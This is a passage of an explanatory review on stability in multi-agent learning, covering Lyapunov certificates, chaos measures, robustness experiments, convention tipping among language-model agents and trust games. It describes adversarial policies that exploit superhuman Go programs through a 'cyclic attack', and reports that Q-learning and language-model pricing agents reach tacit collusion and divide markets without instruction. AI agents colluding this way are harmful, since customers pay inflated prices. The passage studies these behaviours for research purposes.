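A single certificate for a large network would have to cover the states of all agents at once, which *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls intractable. The usual solution is to give each agent i its own function Vᵢ and combine them. Zhou and colleagues require that

Vᵢ(next) ≤ Σⱼ gᵢⱼ Vⱼ + c|dᵢ|

where the sum covers the agent and its neighbours, dᵢ is the disturbance that hits agent i, and c is a constant. The weights gᵢⱼ describe how strongly each neighbour's deviation affects agent i. For every agent, they must add up to at most 1 − ε, for some ε between 0 and 1.

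Let V be the largest of the Vᵢ. Replacing every Vⱼ in the sum by V can only make the right-hand side larger, so

V(next) ≤ (1 − ε) V + c|d|,

where |d| is the largest disturbance to any agent. In the long run V is therefore at most c|d|/ε. If each vehicle's weights are 0.6 for its own deviation and 0.3 for that of the vehicle ahead, ε is 0.1. A disturbance that adds 0.01 per step then leaves V at no more than 0.1. This limit is the same for 5 vehicles and 500.

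The condition excludes the kind of growth seen in the line of ten Q-learners, where each agent doubled the deviation of the one before it. If an agent keeps a share a of its own deviation and takes on a share b of its predecessor's, its deviation settles at b/(1 − a) times its predecessor's. This ratio is below 1 exactly when a + b is below 1.

A line of vehicles is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from one vehicle to the next. In one simulated test with a large, slow disturbance, Zhou and colleagues found that the original vehicle policy amplified speed errors from one vehicle to the next by a factor of up to 4.6. After they retrained the policy with certificates, the factor was 0.99.

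The networks of 50 vehicles and of 50 power inverters appear to be the largest with formally verified neural certificates. The table gives the average combined time for training and verification.

| System | Agents | All agents | Representative agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 1,773 seconds | 1,108 seconds |
| Vehicle platoon | 50 | Not finished after 4 hours | 1,108 seconds |
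| Drone formation | 20 | Not finished after 4 hours | 1,210 seconds |
| Power grid | 50 | Not finished after 4 hours | 1,051 seconds |

The larger networks were feasible only because many agents occupy equivalent positions and follow identical equations. Zhou and colleagues prove that such agents can share a certificate, so the program has to check only one of each kind, which is why 50 vehicles took no longer than 10. A platoon of vehicles that all behave differently would lose most of this advantage, though a further theorem allows some variation if the differences enter the equations in a simple way.

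The guarantee also depends on a model, because Zhou and colleagues verify the policies against a neural network that imitates the real dynamics. They require an extra margin to cover the network's errors, and calculate it using a limit on how fast the real dynamics can vary, which they assume is known from physics. If that limit is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real vehicles.

Two papers extend such certificates to more realistic networks. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) allows an agent's neighbours to change as it moves, and adds a guarantee that robots and vehicles avoid unsafe states. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) covers large networks in which agents respond to each other with a delay.

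Without neural networks, stability can be checked for much larger systems. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* certifies the stability of systems with up to 2,000 state variables, using one recorded run from each part of the system. The method requires the dynamics to be polynomial.

All these certificates hold only for fixed policies, so each further round of training requires a new check.

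### Measuring how learners move

When the learning rule has too many variables for a proof, researchers can still study recorded runs. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026; first released in 2025) uses four measurements.

The stationary distribution shows where the agents spend their time after the early part of training. If it is concentrated around one point, the agents have settled there, whereas a ring suggests a cycle. A single number, calculated from the variances and covariances of the recorded values, summarises how spread out the distribution is.

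The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which two nearby paths separate. A small initial distance between them grows roughly like exp(λt). A negative exponent indicates a stable resting point, a value near zero indicates a cycle, and a positive value indicates chaos. Rudd-Jones and colleagues estimate λ by finding times when the agents were in almost the same state and tracking how their paths then diverge.

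A recurrence plot has time on both axes and a dot wherever the agents' states at the two times were close. Regularly spaced diagonal lines show that the agents keep repeating the same path, while scattered dots suggest randomness or chaos.

The fractal dimension D describes the shape of the set of states that the agents visit. The share of pairs of recorded states that are less than r apart grows roughly like r^D for small r. Doubling r doubles the number of close pairs on a line, so D = 1, and quadruples it on a surface, so D = 2. D is 0 for a single point, and a fractional value above 1 can indicate chaos.

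Rudd-Jones and colleagues applied these measurements to independent deep Q-networks, in which each agent uses its own neural network to estimate the value of each of its actions. The table shows averages over 8 runs with different random seeds. In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover different landmarks without colliding.

| Environment | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Fractal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
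| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |

The agents clearly move much more in Matching Pennies than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is less clear whether this movement is chaotic or cyclic. An exponent of 0.039 means that small differences double about every 18 steps, and by the paper's criteria both this and a dimension of 1.154 would indicate chaos. Rudd-Jones and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as a cycle, and the regular diagonals in their recurrence plot support this reading.

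Noise could explain the positive exponent. Two states that happen to be very close usually drift apart under random shocks, even if the learning rule is not chaotic. For the same reason, this method will rarely give a negative exponent for agents that have settled at a noisy resting point. The value near zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore compatible with a stable equilibrium, but it doesn't show how fast the agents would return after a disturbance. Measuring that speed requires disturbing the agents deliberately.

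The labels C and D are probably also swapped in the paper's payoff table for the Prisoner's Dilemma. As printed, an agent that chooses C earns 1 instead of 0 if the other agent chooses C, and 5 instead of 3 if the other chooses D. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual C, which pays 1 each, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe the outcome as mutual defection. With Boltzmann exploration, the agents mostly settled at this equilibrium, although mutual D would have paid them 3 each.

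### Discounting and exploration

Rudd-Jones and colleagues also varied two settings in Matching Pennies. One was the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to future rewards. Cycling weakened as the discount factor approached 1. Future rewards add the same amount to the value of both actions in this game, so the effect probably comes from how the networks learn rather than from the agents' incentives.

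The other setting was the amount of exploration left at the end of training. The agents used ε-greedy exploration, choosing a random action in a share ε of rounds and otherwise the action that looked best. Rudd-Jones and colleagues report that the agents settled at a fixed point when no exploration was left, although, judging by the scale of their plot, the fractal dimension was well above zero. A little exploration led to cycles, and more made the movement less regular. At ε = 0.4, with a discount factor of 0.5, the recurrence plot looked almost completely random.

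In the Q-learning dynamics, by contrast, more exploration always made Matching Pennies more stable. An ε-greedy agent switches abruptly when a different action starts to look better, rather than shifting gradually as it would under Boltzmann exploration, so designers cannot assume that theorems about Boltzmann exploration apply to it.

### Why finite runs cannot rule out rare escapes

Suppose researchers train a system 8 times and the agents never leave the acceptable region. If each run had a 31 per cent chance of an escape, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 8 runs without an escape therefore show only that the chance of one is below about 31 per cent per run. Reducing this limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without an escape.

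The length of the runs matters too. The recurrence plots of Rudd-Jones and colleagues cover about 14,000 time steps. Even if eight runs of that length had no escapes, escapes could still happen once every 37,000 steps on average, or about 27 times in a million steps.

In the Stag Hunt with rare mistakes, the ten agents left the stag equilibrium after about 9,000 rounds on average. There is a 41 per cent chance that eight tests of 1,000 rounds each would all miss this, in which case the agents would appear settled on every measurement.

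## How do learned multi-agent systems respond to disturbances in experiments and in the field?

Researchers have subjected learned multi-agent systems to noise, faulty members, hostile opponents and sudden losses of resources to test how well the systems withstand disturbances and recover from them. These experiments measure resistance only to the disturbances tested, and a finite set of runs does not prove stability.

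### Noise and faults in cooperative teams

The *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is the largest such test of cooperative reinforcement learning, in which all agents receive the same reward. It covers 18 tasks in four simulators, which model robot hands, drone swarms, road traffic and voltage control in power grids. The study varied one training setting at a time, which gave 34 variants. Training each variant on every task with five random seeds produced 3,060 sets of policies. The study scored each set under 27 conditions, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

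The study measures robustness and resilience separately. Robustness is the reward that fixed policies collect while a disturbance lasts. Resilience is the reward collected after a disturbance has pushed the system into an unusual state and been switched off. Robustness is loosely related to input-to-state stability, and resilience to asymptotic stability. However, total reward does not show how long recovery takes, because a team that recovers slowly and then performs very well can score the same as one that recovers at once and then performs moderately.

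Two cases with pairs of drones show that a team can have one property without the other. When an attacker slightly distorted what the drones observed, they reached the area around their targets but kept drifting off. Once the distortion ended, they flew to their targets without trouble. In another task, the drones coped with extra obstacles but failed to recover when they restarted close to the target. They accelerated too hard, overshot and struggled to settle, probably because they had rarely started so close in training. (The study's appendix attaches the labels "robust" and "resilient" to these cases the wrong way round.)

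The disturbances had fixed sizes. When they affected every agent's actions, each agent had a 10 per cent probability of following a disruptive policy instead of its own. When they affected only one agent's actions, the probability was 20 per cent, although the appendix gives 100 per cent for the strongest attack. Observation errors had a size of 0.1 when they affected every agent and 0.2 when they affected only one. The researchers also varied physical properties such as mass and speed, sampled 50 combinations and reported the worst result.

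Some of these last tests also changed the reward formula, for example the penalty for drone collisions. A fixed policy behaves the same under a new formula but gets a different score, so part of the measured loss may not reflect any change in behaviour.

The teams that cooperated best in normal conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as disturbances did more damage. Success against one type of disturbance was also a poor predictor of success against another. Teams that coped with disturbed actions could fail when their observations were wrong, and teams that coped with small errors in every member could fail when one member made large errors.

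The training method partly explains these differences. The algorithm MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, and its policies coped best with disturbed actions. Two other algorithms, MAPPO and HAPPO, did better with faulty observations. They reward randomness early in training, but their policies usually become nearly deterministic by the end. Increasing this reward made their policies more robust and resilient, partly because the agents visited a wider range of states, according to the study. In the Q-learning dynamics, by contrast, the stabilising effect of exploration depends on the agents continuing to explore.

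Choosing the best training settings for each task raised robustness by about 35 per cent and resilience by about 60 per cent on average. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers chose the settings by these same scores. But the settings also improved ERNIE, a separate method designed for robustness, by 66 and 83 per cent, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

### Trained opponents in Go

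Random noise rarely exposes a system's weakest point, but an opponent trained to find it can. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". With 64 visits per move, it already plays better than the best humans.

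The attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network for its response in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. Training began against weaker, earlier versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

The first attacker exploited a detail of the scoring rules by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker.

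The second attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late to save the stones. This "cyclic attack" won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level, and 72 per cent when it used ten million visits per move. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can carry out the attack unaided.

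### Why strong self-play is not equilibrium play

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against every opponent. If the players take each colour equally often and there are no draws, that minimum is a 50 per cent chance of winning. The exploitability of a strategy is how far its worst result falls below this guarantee:

Exploitability = (win rate of the best possible opponent) − ½

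Exploitability is zero at equilibrium and can be at most 0.5. If the attacker played each colour equally often, its 97 per cent win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, since the best possible opponent might do better.

Self-play results cannot reveal this weakness, because any program wins half its games against an identical copy. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a program that always plays rock draws every game against itself but loses every game to paper. A learner would soon discover paper by trying it. The cyclic attack is much harder to discover by chance because it takes a long series of moves, most of which would be poor against a human.

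Some idealised forms of self-play have been proven to converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, for example when each player always finds the best reply to the average of its opponent's past play. These proofs do not apply to KataGo, because its training only improves on its current play with a limited search. The training can end at a local equilibrium that a very different strategy would beat.

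The attacker beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but it loses to amateurs. This is a clear exception to the usual pattern, in which A usually beats C if A beats B and B beats C. Earlier research suggested that this pattern becomes more reliable as skill increases, so before the attack one could argue that such gaps matter less among strong players.

### Repairs to the Go programs

KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that contain the cyclic attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website that accompanies the research, reports that by May 2023 the retrained program beat the original attacker in 94 per cent of games even without search.

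But the original attacker had not adapted to the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against KataGo and against two further defences of their own.

One of these defences alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the repaired program. With enough search, each repaired program usually beat all earlier attackers. The final program still lost to an attacker that had no exposure to the earlier rounds and had trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power.

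The other defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches and might therefore fail to recognise large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of top human players but also lost to the cyclic attack.

The table gives the results of the most important attacks. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

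| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick: KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
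| After nine rounds of repair | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost always lost once the repaired program searched more, though the original attack had worked at every level of search. But none of the repaired programs was safe from a new attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations of the old one that a human could easily counter.

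In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) again conclude that none of the defences withstands attackers that adapt to it. In the 2024 version, they suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might work, because defending against any single attack takes little compute. They also suggest methods that look for equilibria more directly, and programs that keep learning while they play.

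### Braking waves in traffic

Road traffic offers a physical test of string stability. Even slight amplification compounds, as it did along the line of ten Q-learners. If each car's drop in speed is 20 per cent larger than that of the car ahead, a small initial drop is 4.3 times as large after eight cars.

Human drivers amplify disturbances. In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (Sugiyama et al., 2008), 22 drivers followed each other around a circular track 230 metres long. Nothing blocked the road, but small variations in speed grew into a jam that moved backwards through the line. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern et al., 2018), researchers repeated the experiment with more than 20 cars and damped the waves by controlling the speed of one. That car's controller was designed by hand, so the experiment did not test a learned policy.

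The same is true of the best-known test of commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, collected data from seven 2018 car models and fitted a mathematical model to each. All seven amplified disturbances. In another test with a line of identical cars, a 6 mph drop in speed at the front grew to 25 mph, and the last car's cruise control switched itself off.

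In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and industry partners ran a much larger test that included learned policies. It drove 100 specially equipped cars in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. A central program suggested speeds based on traffic data, and a controller in each car adjusted its driving. Some of these controllers were trained with reinforcement learning in simulations based on recorded traffic from the same motorway. The researchers trained the policy as a single agent and copied it to many cars, so the cars had not learned together, and they did not continue to learn on the road.

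In a 2025 account of the test, the researchers who developed the learned controllers estimate from camera recordings that traffic near the controlled cars used 15 to 20 per cent less energy. This suggests that the cars smoothed the flow, but the estimate compares vehicles at different distances from the controlled cars, so other differences between those vehicles may contribute. The disturbances also came from everyday traffic, so the estimate does not measure how much the learned policy shrinks a braking wave of a given size.

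### Overturning a convention among language-model agents

Language models can also form stable patterns of behaviour when they interact. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The agents remembered only their own recent interactions, but the whole population eventually settled on one name. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name.

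The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from about 2 per cent to about two thirds of the population, depending on the model and on which name the population had adopted. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola et al., 2018) found a threshold of about 25 per cent in a similar experiment with people.

A simple model shows how small differences between agents can produce such a wide range. Suppose each agent remembers its last five partners and uses the new name if at least k of them did. Let c be the share of committed agents and q the total share of agents that use the new name. In a large population, q settles where

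q = c + (1 − c) f(q),

where f(q) is the probability that at least k of five random partners use the new name. The old convention survives only if this equation has a solution with a low q, which it has for small c.

| New-name partners needed before an agent switches | Committed share that overturns the convention |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 17% |
| 4 of 5 | 40% |
| 5 of 5 | 80% |

A slight preference for one of the names can therefore change the threshold several times over. The convention also collapses with little warning. If agents switch at three of five, a committed share of 16 per cent persuades only about 8 per cent of the other agents at any time, but 17 per cent eventually persuades all of them. If the committed agents then leave, the population keeps the new name. A temporary disturbance has moved the agents permanently to another equilibrium, as did the fault in the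 Stag Hunt that exceeded the limit.

### Faulty and greedy team members

The damage a faulty agent does to a shared task depends on how the team is organised. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced errors into the messages of individual agents on tasks such as programming and translation. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in teams where one agent supervised others that also talked to each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the two other structures tested. Adding an agent to check and correct messages recovered much of the loss. The experiments cover particular tasks and error rates, so they do not show that supervision always helps, and a faulty supervisor could do more harm than a faulty subordinate.

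Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, compared language-model agents with people when one member of the group was greedy. The players collected apples from six trees. Apples grew back faster when more of them remained, and a tree disappeared for good if someone took its last apple. The greedy member was a bot that harvested continuously without regard for the trees. One to three times per run, the researchers also removed apples at random from trees that had more than one, giving each apple a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of removal.

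Their resilience score compares the disturbed run with a baseline. If the disturbance starts at time t₁, does its worst damage at t₂, and the run ends at t₃, the score for one indicator is

ρ = [ t₁ + F (t₂ − t₁) + R (t₃ − t₂) ] / t₃,

where F and R are the average ratios of the disturbed value to the baseline before and after the worst point. (The paper prints F and R as integrals instead of averages, but then an undisturbed run would not score 1.) For example, suppose a disturbance starts at step 100 and does its worst damage at step 200 of a 500-step run. If F is 0.8 and R is 0.6, the score is 0.72. If the group recovers enough to raise R to 0.9, the score is 0.90.

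The final score is the harmonic mean of four indicators: the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally the players share the apples, and how often they get to eat. A single bad result lowers the score sharply. For example, three indicators at 0.9 and one at 0.3 give a score of 0.6, whereas their ordinary average is 0.75.

Groups of people kept high scores in all nine combinations of shocks, and talking to each other made only a modest difference. GPT-4 agents did much worse as shocks became more frequent and severe. Exchanging messages helped them at every level, but their scores still dropped when shocks were both frequent and severe. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people left the last apples on the trees while the agents tended to take them.

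The scores reflect both resistance to shocks and ordinary skill, because all four groups are compared with one baseline calculated from their typical results without shocks. A group that manages the trees poorly without shocks gets a lower score with them, even if the shocks do it no additional harm. All groups also faced the nine scenarios in the same order, so their experience increased along with the severity of the scenarios.

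### How trust breaks and recovers

Agents can protect themselves from faulty partners by checking their partners' work, but checking has a cost. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, uses this cost to measure trust. In her game, a team of four needs a password made up of the answers to four puzzles. Each agent knows one answer and can pay a coin to check another. If an agent announces the correct password, all surviving agents escape, but a wrong password kills the agent that announces it. If no agent announces a password, a random agent dies.

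Three agents in each team used the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it gave wrong answers. The other agents had to infer its errors, for example from a teammate's death. They played up to eleven games in a row and could remember earlier ones. Chen measured trust by comparing how often these agents checked answers with how often the same model checked them without memory of earlier games.

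| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a reliable partner | After one failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The first four models checked 58 to 85 per cent less when their partner proved reliable. A single failure at the start removed most or all of this reduction for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, and part of it for Opus and GPT-5.1. Chen says the failure raised the number of checks well above the level for a reliable partner, but the table shows no such increase for Sonnet. The averages hide a small effect because they include the first game only for the reliable partner. If Sonnet checked as often in that game as it does without memory,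 leaving the game out would make its average for a reliable partner about 1.9.

In another version, the partner was reliable for three games and then failed twice. Average checks over the games with correct answers rose to 2.51 for Opus and 2.87 for Sonnet. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the partner that had failed once, while Opus and Sonnet checked the whole team. Trust recovered more slowly than it had formed. Checking declined again as the partner gave correct answers, but most models did not return to their earlier low level within eleven games.

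Two failures in a row caused more suspicion than two failures far apart. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the faulty partner in the first case and 24 per cent in the second. Chen suggests that the agents carry a short summary of the past, in which consecutive failures stand out as a pattern. The way she averages the results may also contribute, because when the failures are far apart, some of the games counted take place after only one failure.

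More checking did not make teams safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which formed almost no trust, did worst in every scenario with failures, and 99 per cent of its deaths happened because nobody announced a password. This result depends on the rules of the game, which penalise indecision. The samples are also small, with ten runs for each failure pattern and five with a reliable partner.

### Communication and variability

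Messages helped the GPT-4 agents recover from shocks, and they can also make undisturbed behaviour more regular. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of the conditions, each agent could send a non-binding message of one sentence before every round. Lore and Heydari ran 100 games per condition and described the game in six ways, such as a business or an environmental problem.

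The researchers calculated the average cooperation rate in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten averages, and measured the typical distance between the averages and the curve. Messages usually reduced this distance. For the model Qwen 2.5, it fell from 0.374 to 0.058 with the neutral description and from 0.408 to 0.005 with the business description. The effect was smaller for Falcon 3, whose cooperation was already more regular, and in a few cases messages increased the distance. When the researchers removed random sampling from the models' answers or placed the agents in networks, the benefit of messages depended on the model.

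Random noise alone cannot explain Qwen's distances, although Lore and Heydari interpret a large distance as noise. Each average covers about 200 decisions. If these were independent, chance would move the average by only about 0.035, and even if the two agents in each pair always acted alike, by only about 0.05. A distance near 0.4 means that most agents changed their behaviour in the same rounds. For example, if all agents alternated together between cooperation and defection, the distance would be about 0.5, even though the next round would be predictable.

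A small distance can also be misleading. If half of the pairs always cooperated and the other half always defected, the average would stay at 50 per cent and the distance would be zero, but an observer could not predict how a new pair would behave. The experiment shows that messages can make average behaviour smoother, but because it includes no disturbance, it does not test whether the agents would return to that behaviour after one.

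## Does stability make a multi-agent system trustworthy?

A stable system returns to its equilibrium whether or not that equilibrium is desirable. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strict equilibrium, so small payoff errors do not remove it, and learners return to it after a push. If an agent's partner cooperates with probability q, defecting earns the agent 2 − q more than cooperating, which is always at least 1. If both agents start by cooperating 99 per cent of the time and then follow the replicator dynamics, both defect 99 per cent of the time after about 6.6 units of time.

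In the learning equations, a temporary correction is a disturbance like any other. A faster return to equilibrium lowers the bound D/r on the effect of faults, but it also reduces the effect of a regulator's correction. To change the outcome permanently, the regulator has to change the game. Paying each agent 1.5 for every cooperative move makes mutual cooperation a second strict equilibrium, but agents that already defect will keep defecting. Mutual defection stops being an equilibrium only when the payment exceeds 2.

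### High prices that come back

Whether an outcome is harmful also depends on who judges it. Suppose two firms play the same game, where cooperating means charging a high price and defecting means charging a low one. Their customers would prefer both to defect. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price, but firms that meet repeatedly and remember past prices can punish each other for undercutting. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 1 more in that round. If both firms then charge the low price for two rounds, it earns 1 less in each. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next round relative to the current one. Undercutting doesn't pay if δ + δ² is at least 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high in this way without an agreement.

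*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learning algorithms can discover such strategies by trial and error. In the main experiment, two simulated firms chose among 15 prices, and each remembered the previous period's prices. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and could not communicate. They explored less over time, and a session ended once neither algorithm's preferred responses had changed for 100,000 periods. On average, the firms then earned 85 per cent of the extra profit that full collusion would have added to the competitive profit, meaning the profit in the equilibrium of a single round.

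The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period. The other algorithm cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 per cent of cases, this response made the forced cut unprofitable.

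After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues regard this as a sign of punishment, because they would not expect it from a system that mechanically returns to rest. But stable systems can move away from equilibrium before they return, as in the earlier example of deviations that grow before they shrink. Better evidence for punishment is that undercutting was unprofitable, and that algorithms without memory, which cannot punish, priced close to the competitive level.

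The strategies were fixed during this test, so it concerns the closed-loop dynamics, with the previous prices as the state. In 92 per cent of sessions, the algorithms returned to their long-run prices from every one of the 225 possible price pairs. Because the strategies were deterministic, checking every pair proves global stability for the two programs in each of those sessions. A system can therefore have the strongest guarantee against temporary disturbances and still overcharge its customers.

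Exploration during training may have contributed to this resilience. Each algorithm's random price changes kept interrupting the high prices, so coordination could last only if it recovered from them. Changes in the set of firms weakened coordination more. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two firms to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. When one firm entered and left the market at random, the gain was below 60 per cent, and many price cuts became profitable.

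These algorithms learned slowly, taking about 850,000 periods per session with typical settings. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites some evidence from real markets, in work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. In places with two competing sellers, margins rose once both used pricing software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that the programs respond to each other, although higher margins alone don't show that they punish price cuts.

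### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training period. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Fish and colleagues tested whether language-model agents would reach high prices without being told to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents did so under a range of prompts, and possibly faster than reinforcement learners.

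Keppo and colleagues tested whether this collusion persists when the sellers differ. Most of their agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but not the formula for demand, and its prompt specified how far ahead to plan.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted language model | 10% |
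| Two language models, one with less price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learner with a fixed policy | 2% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how patience and data affect whether firms undercut each other. If firms punish a price cut by charging the low price forever, undercutting doesn't pay as long as the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. A short-sighted firm with a lower δ undercuts anyway. If rivals notice only half of all cuts, the threshold rises to 2/3 because punishment is less likely.

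Keppo and colleagues conclude that more competitors break up collusion, but three sellers charged more than two, and prices fell only when a fourth joined. They also write that combining different types of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely, but with a Q-learner that kept learning, prices were still 8 per cent above the competitive level, about the same as with unequal data. Differences in model size hardly changed the final price, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. In a further test with GPT-5-mini, explicitly telling the agents to avoid collusion affected their behaviour.

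These figures describe price levels, not how quickly the agents would return to high prices after a forced cut. Sellers can also coordinate on things other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which language-model firms with lasting memory divided up markets, each specialising in certain products, without messaging each other.

A competition authority may therefore want to make a system less stable. Different algorithms, separate data and new competitors could all help. But engineers who want a traffic network or a power grid to settle would treat these as disturbances.

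### Are learnable mixed equilibria good for the agents?

Mutual defection is bad for the agents themselves. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) ask whether learners can also settle at a mixed equilibrium that is bad for all of them. They prove that, in a restricted sense, this cannot happen if the equilibrium has a property they call uniform stability.

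A joint strategy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other joint strategy gives every agent a strictly higher payoff. So and Ma apply this test to only part of the payoffs. Learners respond to differences between the payoffs of their own actions, and these differences stay the same if one adds an amount that depends only on what the others do. Games that differ only by such amounts are strategically equivalent. To remove these amounts, So and Ma replace agent i's payoff uᵢ with

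fᵢ(x) = uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(pᵢ, x₋ᵢ),

where p is the equilibrium. This is what the agent gains by playing xᵢ instead of its equilibrium strategy while the others play x₋ᵢ. The equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no joint strategy makes this gain positive for every agent.

Uniform stability is a condition on the matrix J, which lists how strongly each agent's incentives respond to each agent's strategy. As in Hart and Mas-Colell's proof, the diagonal blocks of J are zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Agents may also learn at different speeds or favour some changes of strategy over others. To represent this, So and Ma multiply J by H⁻¹, where H is a positive-definite matrix with one block per agent and zeros elsewhere. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if, for every such H, all eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are purely imaginary. These eigenvalues also add up to zero, so if one had a negative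 real part, another would have a positive one, and some deviations would grow. The equilibrium is locally uniformly stable if the condition also holds at all nearby joint strategies.

They prove that a locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal, at least compared with nearby joint strategies. In Matching Pennies, where u and v are again the deviations from half-half, the agents' gains are 4uv and −4uv, so they can never both be positive. With learning speeds set by positive numbers h₁ and h₂, the eigenvalues are ±4i/√(h₁h₂), imaginary for every choice of speeds.

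The mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt is unstable, and both agents can gain by leaving it together. If they deviate by u and v, each gains 7uv, so both do better when they deviate in the same direction. The eigenvalues are ±7/√(h₁h₂), and because one is positive, the agents move away from the equilibrium.

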